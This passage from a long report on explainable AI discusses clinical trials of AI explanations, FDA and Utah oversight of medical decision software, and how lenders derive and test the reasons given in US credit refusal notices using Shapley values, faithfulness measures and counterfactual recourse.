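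Other trials have found less benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's predictions, and then with a heat map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the predictions and to 88.5 per cent with the heat map added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias.

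Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people recognise errors. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants used a model that identifies genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When its prediction was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 on average with explanations and by 0.056 without. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and by 0.296 without. Useful explanations should produce this pattern, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm that the explanations had this effect.

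*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, also cites an experiment in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But it links both very reassuring explanations and time pressure to excessive reliance on AI. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts gained no significant benefit. In the skin-diagnosis experiments cited by *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, lay people with explanations were more inclined to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians resisted incorrect advice better. Less experienced users may therefore benefit most from explanations and also be the most easily misled by them.

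### How the form of advice affects treatment

If the sepsis alert proves correct, the doctor has to choose a treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that helps choose between combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The model compares the patient with similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under each of 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest risk.

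Judged on the records of 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations were better overall than the original clinicians' decisions. But this advantage disappeared in some complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. Doctors are most likely to want help with these cases.

The researchers then randomly assigned 228 US critical care physicians to one of three forms of AI advice and gave each physician up to six complex cases, one of them without advice. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

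| Advice shown | Optimal treatment chosen | Optimal treatment if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups given advice did significantly better or worse than physicians without advice. But those who saw one recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, even though the recommendation was usually not the best choice. When the recommendation was poor, they sometimes followed it, but more often they chose a plan one step away, with slightly different amounts of fluid or medication. These nearby plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

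This may partly explain why poor advice did less damage here than in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. A specialist can adjust a dose, but a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis can't make a similar small correction. The two experiments also differed in their participants and models, so this explanation is only a possibility.

The result also bears on a proposal called evaluative AI, which *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* uses to interpret the cerebral palsy study. The proposal is that software should give evidence for and against several possibilities and let the user choose, instead of recommending one answer and defending it. Some physicians in the sepsis experiment found conflicting suggestions confusing or frustrating, which suggests that several options are not automatically better than one. But the experiment varied the form of the advice, and did not test whether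 evidence for and against each option would have helped.

### Whether validation matters more than explanation

Some writers conclude that medicine should worry less about explaining models and more about validating them, which means testing how well they work on suitable patients. The philosopher Alex John London argued this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were justified because they had good evidence that it worked. London argued that a well-tested model should be treated the same way, and that insisting on an explanation could mean giving up a more accurate model.

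Ghassemi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of explanation methods. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, they argue that common methods may not achieve their aims for individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation. The experiment with biased models supports their argument. Showing clinicians the explanations did not protect them from the models' bias, but testing the models on suitable patients could have exposed it before any clinician saw a prediction.

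Critics of this position point out that validation can miss problems too. For example, it measures only how well a model predicts the outcome its developers chose. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* describes a widely used algorithm that identified patients who needed extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. At the same predicted risk, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, so the algorithm was less likely to identify Black patients who needed help. A test of how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this. But knowing that the model predicted costs instead of illness was enough to suspect a problem, without any elaborate explanation method.

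Averages can also hide failures, as they did for the complex sepsis patients. The pneumonia model poses a harder problem, because its low risk estimates for patients with asthma were accurate only under existing care. Both cases suggest that validation has to cover the patients and the decision the hospital will use the model for.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a different objection, that accuracy does not show how a recommendation affects a doctor's thinking. The same recommendation might help one doctor reason and lead another to stop looking for alternatives too soon, depending on when it appears and what else the doctor is dealing with. On this account, a useful explanation would help distinguish between the alternatives, show the evidence for and against each, and identify missing information.

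One compromise, from a systematic review cited in *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management*, is to accept an accurate but unexplained model for low-risk screening and require a full justification for high-risk interventions. Requiring a justification makes patients safer only if it helps doctors notice errors, which the experiments have not reliably shown.

The case for putting validation first seems strong, but explanations need validation too. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors reject bad advice, someone should test whether it does, using advice that is sometimes wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes comparing predictions alone, predictions with an explanation, and predictions with both an explanation and a measure of uncertainty. It also proposes recording when clinicians overrule the software and which groups of patients the software fails.

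### Choosing a system and explaining a result

A hospital has to consider how common a condition is among its own patients, because this affects the share of a model's alerts that are correct. Suppose a sepsis model detects 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other patients. On a ward where 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it gives 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47 per cent of its alerts are correct. On a ward where 20 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it gives 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14 per cent are correct and staff have more reason to ignore them.

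To work this out from the manufacturer's two percentages, a hospital would also need to know how common sepsis was on its own wards. Even those percentages may not hold there. The earlier X-ray studies showed how far accuracy can fall at a new hospital, and it may also differ between groups of patients. In the survey for *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, 62 per cent of 941 academic physicians were concerned that medical AI could replicate human biases. A hospital could measure the model's local performance before it affected anyone's care by running it for a while without showing its alerts to staff.

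Patients do not usually need these figures in that form. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends telling them in plain language what a result means, how certain it is, and whether it changes their options. It also recommends distinguishing the software's estimate from the clinician's recommendation. For sepsis, a doctor might say that the software has flagged a possible infection, that such alerts are often wrong, and that the patient's low blood pressure is a separate reason to start antibiotics now.

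The patient can then ask about the doctor's reason as well as the software. Clinicians in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* also thought a stated rationale would help them discuss a decision with the patient. But a doctor who repeats a post-hoc explanation as a medical reason may mislead the patient, because the feature that most influenced the model may not be what is making the patient ill.

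### US rules on decision-support software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives guidance on which software the law excludes.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it did so without seeking public comment, and that its commissioner presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA reissued the document on 29 January with a minor correction. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of that version, software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

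1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart recording.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

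The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition about independent review by stating what the software is for, which patients it covers and what information it uses. They should also describe in plain language how it works, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies, including any groups for which its performance is untested or highly variable. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and any missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and even if the company keeps its methods secret.

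Most of this is close to what clinicians ask for in interviews, and little of it requires a feature attribution. But the reasons for an individual recommendation still matter. One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, that suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails the condition because it does not adequately disclose its inputs, gives too little detail about its training and test data, and does not identify the key variables behind its recommendations.

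The hypothetical sepsis alert would be a device, however well its developer explained it. The FDA considers that professionals making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that people rely too much on automated advice when short of time. For the same reason, software that predicts a patient's risk of heart problems over the next 24 hours may be regulated, while software that predicts the long-term risk may be exempt. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the 2026 revision moved the restriction on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the overall approach, and that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is urgent.

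Software that reads X-rays is also a device, because it analyses medical images. So is software that makes recommendations directly to patients. Hospitals can still use software that counts as a device, but the FDA's rules for devices apply, and these can require the agency to review the software before a company sells it. Broadly, the law exempts some software from those rules when a professional can check its recommendations.

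It is therefore important that professionals can check the recommendations. Under the guidance, which is not legally binding, developers may sometimes need to test whether users can do this. The explanations did little to help clinicians with the biased models, so it would be reasonable to expect such a test more often and to include some incorrect recommendations in it.

### Staged review in Utah

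Doctors can also check a system's decisions directly, before or after they reach patients. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in Becker's Hospital Review on 5 October that Utah had approved software from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review:

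1. For 100 patients, a physician reviews and approves each prescription before it goes to the patient.
2. For 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards every day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample of the prescriptions each week.

The software serves only adults, does not treat severe acne and cannot prescribe oral medicines. It uses images of the face and structured medical information to choose from treatments approved in advance. These safeguards limit the harm from mistakes and give physicians a chance to find them, without requiring anyone to understand how the model works.

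The reviews are much better at finding common errors than rare ones because they cover a limited number of patients. If the software made a particular serious error in 1 of every 200 patients, there would be about a 61 per cent chance that it would not occur among the first 100. Among 500 patients, the chance would still be about 8 per cent.

A rule for moving between stages makes such a scheme stricter. In another Utah pilot, software from the company Legion handles prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce lets the software move to the next stage only if physicians agree with more than 98 per cent of its first 250 decisions (at most four disagreements), and then with more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000 (at most nine). But agreement does not prove that a treatment worked, and physicians who see the software's choice first may accept some prescriptions that they would not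 have written themselves.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for Nolla Health for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement. It also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that results from the software's outputs.

Staged review has been controversial in Utah. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the medical licensing board urged the state in a letter to suspend an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to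 Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that several pilot designs make human review occasional instead of continuous. Occasional review may be an acceptable risk for acne creams, but a weekly schedule would be much harder to justify for a drug that can cause serious harm between reviews.

Federal law may also apply to the Nolla pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Under the FDA's guidance, it appears to be a device because it analyses images for a medical purpose and deals directly with patients. It may still not have needed permission in advance, because the FDA chooses not to enforce some of its requirements for certain kinds of software.

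## How lenders select the reasons they give for refusing credit

A good explanation can help medical software in the United States avoid being regulated as a device, but in consumer lending the law requires an explanation. A lender that refuses credit must be able to tell the applicant the principal reasons, whether the decision came from a short points score or a neural network with hundreds of features.

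### What the notice must contain

Congress added the duty to give reasons to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons in an adverse action notice or tell the applicant how to exercise their right to receive them.

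Under the text of the regulation, which BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action* reproduces, a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or an inadequate score. A bank that told the loan applicant "your score of 530 is below our minimum of 625" would be telling the truth but would not be giving a reason. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of the regulation, adds several requirements:

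- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered. If a scoring system led to the refusal, they must relate only to factors scored in that system.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The example is the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
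- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the period was too short.

A notice can be brief. It could list "credit utilisation" and "late payments" without numbers or advice, provided these were the principal reasons.

The reasons must also come from the stage at which the application failed. If an application's score falls in a middle band and a person then reviews and refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If a bank automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

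Under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Those factors explain the score, and listing them does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal.

In India, the Reserve Bank's fair practices code for lenders also requires banks to state in writing the main reasons for rejecting a loan application. These are the reasons that, in the bank's opinion, led to the rejection, whereas the US rule requires the reasons to relate to factors actually scored.

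### The purposes of the notice

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the US notice to two aims. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. This can work only if the reasons are faithful. Otherwise, a lender could refuse someone because of their race and state a harmless reason. The notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their record or correct a mistake in it.

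These aims can call for different reasons. A notice can deter discrimination only if it reveals what the lender relied on, whereas an applicant trying to correct a mistake needs to know which entries would most affect the decision if they were wrong.

### Changes to the rules since 2022

In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular, guidance for the agencies that enforce consumer law, confirming that lenders had to give accurate reasons even when they used complex algorithms to make decisions. A second circular in 2023 covered the proper use of the sample forms for notices. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

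They were among 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew that day. The CFPB objected to guidance in general as a burden on industry. It did not criticise any of the documents individually, as NCLC (2025), an article for lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center, points out. The Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation did not change, so a lender with a complex model still has to give specific and accurate reasons.

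According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule issued on 22 April 2026 removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes. It took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic remain, as Shanklin and colleagues note.

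The changes may not last. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two non-profit groups challenged them in a federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. States can also add requirements. From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The federal notice has to name the factors behind a refusal but doesn't have to show the data.

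### From a score to a list of reasons

Regulation B does not require lenders to use a particular method to choose the principal reasons. The official interpretation gives two examples. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and selects the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. One example uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Lenders may use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either example.

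For an ordinary points score, this is simple subtraction. Suppose the loan model had no 40-point term for the combination of high utilisation and late payments. The refused applicant would lose 60 points for utilisation. Applicants just above the cut-off would lose an average of 30 points if half of them also had high utilisation, so the refused applicant would be 30 points below them on this factor. If half of them had late payments and half had a short history, the differences on those factors would be 25 and 10 points, so utilisation would be the leading reason.

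The actual loan model has that term, and subtraction cannot divide it between the two factors. In 2022, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for models with such combinations, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Calculate the applicant's score. The researchers use the log-odds of default, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of default. A higher value is worse for the applicant.
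2. Choose an approved reference case.
3. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
4. Divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, using the Shapley value.
5. Rank the factors and select those that contributed most to the refusal.

The lender then has to put the selected factors into words. It can use reason codes, each of which stands for a standard phrase such as "credit utilisation".

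With the 700-point reference case, the notice would list utilisation (−80), late payments (−70) and short history (−20), in that order.

If a model adds up points for each factor, averaging these contributions over applicants just above the cut-off gives the same result as the subtraction in the official interpretation. The Shapley procedure is therefore a natural extension of an accepted method. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out that the official interpretation does not specifically address Shapley values for groups of features. For complex models, it is uncertain what would count as a substantially similar result.

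### Choosing the reference case

Five of the eight profiles in the loan model lead to approval, and the bank could use any of them as the reference. The table shows how many points each factor contributes to the refused applicant's score of 530 for each choice of reference.

| Problems in the approved reference case | Reference score | High utilisation | Late payments | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
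| None | 700 | −80 | −70 | −20 |
| Short history | 680 | −80 | −70 | 0 |
| Late payments | 650 | −100 | 0 | −20 |
| High utilisation | 640 | 0 | −90 | −20 |
| Late payments and short history | 630 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

When the reference case also has high utilisation, utilisation contributes nothing, because the two applicants do not differ in it. Late payments then account for the whole 40-point deduction for the combination and become the leading reason. Utilisation no longer appears in the notice, even though lowering it is the only single change that would have led to approval.

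Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference case should be close to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the application instead of approving it, and the first example in the official interpretation uses applicants who only just passed. An applicant also needs to know where they fell short of qualifying, which may differ from where they fell short of an excellent record. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference close to the cut-off, but the example given with it uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

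Comparing an applicant with a very favourable reference can produce reasons that are hard to reconcile with the bank's other decisions. With the 700-point reference, late payments account for 70 points, although the bank approves people with late payments if their credit utilisation is low.

The argument for a reference near the cut-off is persuasive, but the regulation does not require one, since its other example uses the average for all applicants. Choosing a reference near the cut-off also does not settle which reason comes first, because the two closest approved profiles, which score 630 and 640, produce different leading reasons. If the bank averages over equal numbers of both, the contributions are −50 for utilisation, −45 for late payments and −10 for short history. If the 640-point profile made up more than about 53 per cent of the group, late payments would become the leading reason,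 so the reason a person receives can depend on who else applied.

### Comparing blocks of features

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the reference matters in a more realistic model. They simulated five sets of 300,000 credit records so that they would know the true risk of default. The lending model used gradient-boosted trees, many small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. It refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants.

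The researchers sorted the features into six blocks: revolving credit (such as credit cards), delinquency (late payments), age of the credit file, recent applications for credit, instalment debt, and public records. They always replaced a whole block at once because utilisation, for example, depends on the balance and the limit, and replacing only one of the three would create an impossible record. Even so, combining one person's card debt with another's payment history may produce an unrealistic record, and the researchers did not check for this.

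For each refused applicant, they took 50 approved applicants from just inside the cut-off and calculated each block's Shapley value against each of them. With six blocks, each comparison takes 64 runs of the model. They then averaged the results, and the block with the largest contribution became the leading candidate for the reason given to the applicant. Adding up the Shapley values of single features within each block does not generally give the same answer.

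The researchers chose the 50 reference cases from applicants who had only just passed, either at random or by picking those most similar to the refused applicant according to the model's trees. Switching between these methods changed the leading block for 32 per cent of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less, since using the true risks instead of the model's estimates, with the same reference cases, changed the leading block for only about 7 per cent.

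One simulated applicant had an account more than 90 days late and was using 53 per cent of a $30,809 credit limit. Positive contributions in the table raise the estimated log-odds of default.

| | Random applicants who just passed | Most similar applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Their average utilisation | 53% | 27% |
| Share who had an account at least 30 days late | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
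| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total difference to explain | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group used as much of their credit as the applicant but had fewer late payments, so delinquency was the largest factor. Delinquency contributed more than the total difference because other parts of the applicant's record were better than the group's. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, so the applicant differed from them mainly in credit utilisation. The researchers selected this case because the change between groups was unusually large.

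The lender must also choose how to describe a block. A large contribution from revolving credit could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, and the calculation does not separate them. In this case, the similar group had about the same average limit as the applicant but about half the balance, so "utilisation" seems a reasonable description.

Sudjianto and Burakov separately measure how informative a block is about default, using the change in the odds of default when the lender learns that block after knowing all the others. If the estimated risk rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. They state that this measure does not supply the reasons for a refusal. Like removing a feature and retraining, it gives zero to each of two features that record the same missed payment, so a notice based on it would omit the missed payment.

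The researchers also applied the method to 9,443 real records of home-equity credit. Delinquency was the leading block for 39 per cent of the people refused, revolving credit for 32 per cent and age of file for 20 per cent. However, they set the cut-off themselves and had no real notices to compare the results with.

### Early tests of commercial tools

Many lenders would buy software to produce these reasons rather than build it. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports a large test of such software, run by FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford University. Seven technology companies took part, and the researchers also tested open-source tools, including SHAP, LIME and permutation importance.

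The tools had to explain the same lending models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, gradient-boosted trees, and a large neural network that used hundreds of features. Four of the companies also supplied models of their own. All the models were trained on credit records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of US consumers. The credit bureau hid some of the feature names, so the companies could not use their knowledge of lending as fully as they might have at a bank.

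The researchers judged the tools on three criteria. Fidelity meant that a tool reliably identified features related to the model's decision. Consistency meant that different tools identified the same features. Usability meant that the information helped someone do a task, such as improving their chance of approval.

The study covered notices, discrimination and managing risks from models. In each area, some tools identified relevant information about the models. But no tool was best in every area or at every task, and the results depended on how people designed and used the tools. Because the products are from several years ago, the findings are better evidence that a lender needs to test its tool than a guide to which one to buy.

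In an earlier paper from the project, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested whether lenders could make a model fairer by removing the features that a tool had linked to differences between groups. This did not significantly improve fairness and made the models considerably less accurate. Software that searched automatically for fairer models did better. Information about which features drive a result can therefore be relevant without being a good guide to what to change.

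### When measures of faithfulness disagree

A lender that wants to test its notices has to choose a measure of faithfulness, and which notice scores best can depend on the measure. Shanklin and colleagues proved this for three common measures by constructing a small model for which a different explanation scored best on each.

In one example, late payments raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 3, and recent inquiries raise them by 2.5. High credit utilisation and a short credit history raise them by 4, but only when they occur together. The Shapley value divides the 4 equally between these two factors, giving each a contribution of 2. A notice with two reasons therefore lists late payments and recent inquiries, which have the largest contributions.

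Comprehensiveness measures how far the risk falls when the named factors are replaced with favourable values. Sufficiency measures how much of the risk remains when all the other factors are made favourable instead. Higher numbers in the table are better for both measures.

| Factors named in the notice | Fall in log-odds when these factors become favourable | Rise in log-odds that remains when only these factors are unfavourable |
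|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and utilisation | 7 | 3 |
| Utilisation and short history | 4 | 4 |

The notice based on Shapley values scores better on sufficiency. The notice that lists late payments and utilisation scores better on comprehensiveness, because lowering utilisation removes the whole 4-point effect of the combination.

A third measure, infidelity, checks whether the contributions correctly predict how the score changes when the features change. Lowering utilisation alone reduces the log-odds by 4, but its Shapley value is only 2. If the test changes one factor at a time, contributions of 3, 2.5, 4 and 4 would predict every change exactly, although they add up to 13.5 instead of 9.5. A notice based on them would list utilisation and short history first.

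These measures disagree because they test different claims. A notice that names two factors could mean that those factors were enough to produce most of the risk, or that the risk would have been much lower without them. Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight published measures and found that they differed in what an explanation was assumed to mean, which changes to the input they tested, and how they combined the results. They conclude that the instruction to "be faithful" is incomplete unless the purpose of the explanation is also specified.

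### What the law leaves open

The law on adverse action notices, together with its purposes, partly determines which reasons a lender should give. It rules out factors that the model did not score and gives good grounds for comparing the applicant with a reference case near the cut-off. It does not determine how to treat two factors that have a joint effect.

The Shapley value divides a joint effect between the factors that produce it, which avoids counting the effect twice. This is a sensible way to rank reasons if the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the difference in scores. But the regulation does not define principal reasons that way, and the notice does not have to report any shares.

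The educational purpose of the notice supports a different choice of reasons. If the utilisation figure in the lending example were wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the Shapley notice. But an applicant who received that notice, which doesn't mention utilisation, would have no reason to check the figure.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it can miss the reason for a refusal. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is unfavourable, and an applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor would appear to have no effect. The notice could then omit both, even if the penalty caused the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that whoever evaluates the notices report which measure they used and why it suits the purpose, but they do not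 propose a rule that works in every case.

A lender can at least find out how often the two rankings disagree by computing both for each refused applicant. In the loan model, they agree when the reference is the 700-point profile, since correcting each factor alone adds 100, 90 and 20 points, the same order as the Shapley values. They disagree in the four-factor example, but a notice with four reasons could name every factor, which would not be possible for a model with dozens of factors.

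## What people need in order to correct, contest or change a decision

Suppose the bank's notice to the refused applicant lists high credit utilisation, late payments and a short credit history. All three reasons are faithful to the loan model, but how useful they are depends on what the applicant wants to do next. The applicant may want to correct a mistake in the record, contest the decision because they think the bank had poor grounds for refusing even though the record is accurate, or accept the decision and try to qualify next year.

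### Information for each aim

To correct a record, a person needs to see the values the lender used and know where they came from, but doesn't need an explanation of the model. The words "late payments" would alert someone who has always paid on time to a mistake, but someone who has paid late once couldn't tell whether the file shows one late payment or four. The source matters because the mistake may have come from a credit bureau, a company that collects credit records and sells them to lenders, and the lender may be unable to fix it.

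To contest a decision, a person has to know its grounds. The applicant might argue that the late payments date from a stay in hospital, or that the bank has no evidence for deducting an extra 40 points when late payments and high utilisation occur together. The applicant can make the second argument only if they know about the deduction. They also need to reach someone at the bank with the authority to change the decision and enough information to judge the objection.

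To get a better result later, a person needs to know which changes would lead to approval, how large they must be, and whether they are within the person's control. The reasons given for the refusal may not include this information. In the loan model, lowering utilisation alone would give a score of 630 and lead to approval, but removing the late payments alone would give a score of 620, which is too low.

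An applicant who paid every bill on time until the late payments dropped off the record, but didn't reduce the card debt, could therefore be refused again. A stated reason can accurately describe why the model refused an applicant without telling the applicant how to get approved.

Correcting a wrong credit utilisation figure would reverse the lender's decision, but removing late payments recorded by mistake would not. Those late payments are still worth removing because other lenders may use the same record.

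### Counterfactual explanations in use

A counterfactual explanation is designed for the third aim. To find one, software typically searches for the case x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve

where x is the applicant's own case, f is the decision and d measures how far apart two cases are. The result depends heavily on d. If every changed feature counts as one step, the nearest approved case has low utilisation and is otherwise the same as the applicant's. If d measured effort, the nearest case might be different for someone with a large debt, who might find it easier to wait until both other problems had passed. The lender rarely knows enough about a person's circumstances to judge this, so offering several options is safer than offering one.

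The search also needs limits, or the software might recommend impossible changes, such as becoming younger. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives examples from lending. The number of late payments has to be a whole number, a person without a savings account can't have a savings balance, and an account history can't grow by five years unless its owner also ages five years.

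A counterfactual explanation is less useful for contesting a decision. Low utilisation would have led to approval, but that explanation leaves out the late payments, which the applicant might have had good reason to dispute.

### The responsiveness score

US lenders usually send applicants a list of factors instead of a counterfactual explanation. Cheon and colleagues therefore asked which features such a list should contain if its purpose is recourse. They rank features by a responsiveness score, which is the share of feasible changes to one feature that reverse the decision:

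μ(j) = probability that f(x + a) = approve, when a is a random choice from A(j)

Here A(j) is the set of feasible changes to feature j, together with any effects they have on other features. The score is 0 if no feasible change to that feature alone will help, and 1 if every feasible change will.

In one example, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible reductions would therefore lead to approval, so the number of loans scores 2/3. The guarantor feature scores 1 because adding a guarantor would lead to approval, and age scores 0 because the person can't change it. In the loan model, each feature has only one other value, so utilisation scores 1 and the other two features score 0.

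When every feature scores 0, the person may still qualify by changing several at once, or they may have no feasible way to qualify, which the researchers call a fixed prediction. Their example is a model whose two features are whether a person is at least 60 and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings. In the data, most people aged 60 or over failed to repay whatever their savings, so the most accurate model refuses them all, even if they save more.

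The score treats all feasible changes as equally likely, so it depends on where the software sets the limits. Suppose someone earns $30,000 and would need $200,000 to qualify. If the software counts any higher income up to $1 million as feasible, income scores 0.82. If the limit is $250,000, income scores 0.23, even though the applicant's prospects are equally poor in both cases.

Stricter limits on which changes are feasible can raise the score as well as lower it, although Cheon and colleagues describe it as an upper bound when the software excludes only changes that are impossible for everyone. If the 24-year-old could afford to repay only one loan, the only feasible change would be from three loans to two, and the score would rise from 2/3 to 1. A score of 0 is more dependable, because removing options can't create a new way to get approved.

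### The lending experiments

Cheon and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets: 5,842 home-equity credit records with 43 features, 1,000 German loans with 36 features, and 120,268 records from the competition site Kaggle with 23 features. They converted continuous features into categories so they could check every feasible change. They trained three kinds of model on 80 per cent of each dataset and listed up to four features for each person a model rejected.

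The table shows the results for logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. All columns of figures except the first are percentages of the people refused.

| Data and model | Refused | Could qualify by changing one feature | Only by changing several | No route | SHAP list included a feature that could work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 56.1% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.7% |
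| Home equity, boosted trees | 57.0% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% | 17.7% |
| German loans, logistic regression | 22.9% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| German loans, boosted trees | 22.0% | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| Kaggle, logistic regression | 24.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 53.2% |
| Kaggle, boosted trees | 24.8% | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 56.7% |

For logistic regression on the home-equity data, 77.3 per cent of the SHAP lists and 92.7 per cent of the LIME lists contained no feature that could reverse the decision by itself. These figures overstate the methods' failures, because no such feature existed for 59 per cent of the people refused. SHAP listed at least one for just over half of the other 41 per cent.

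On the German data, the failure was mostly due to SHAP. Nearly three-quarters of the people whom the logistic regression refused could have qualified by changing one feature, but SHAP's lists of the top four features never included one that worked. Only nine of the 36 features could change. When the researchers removed the other 27 before choosing the top four, 34.9 per cent of the lists included a feature that could work.

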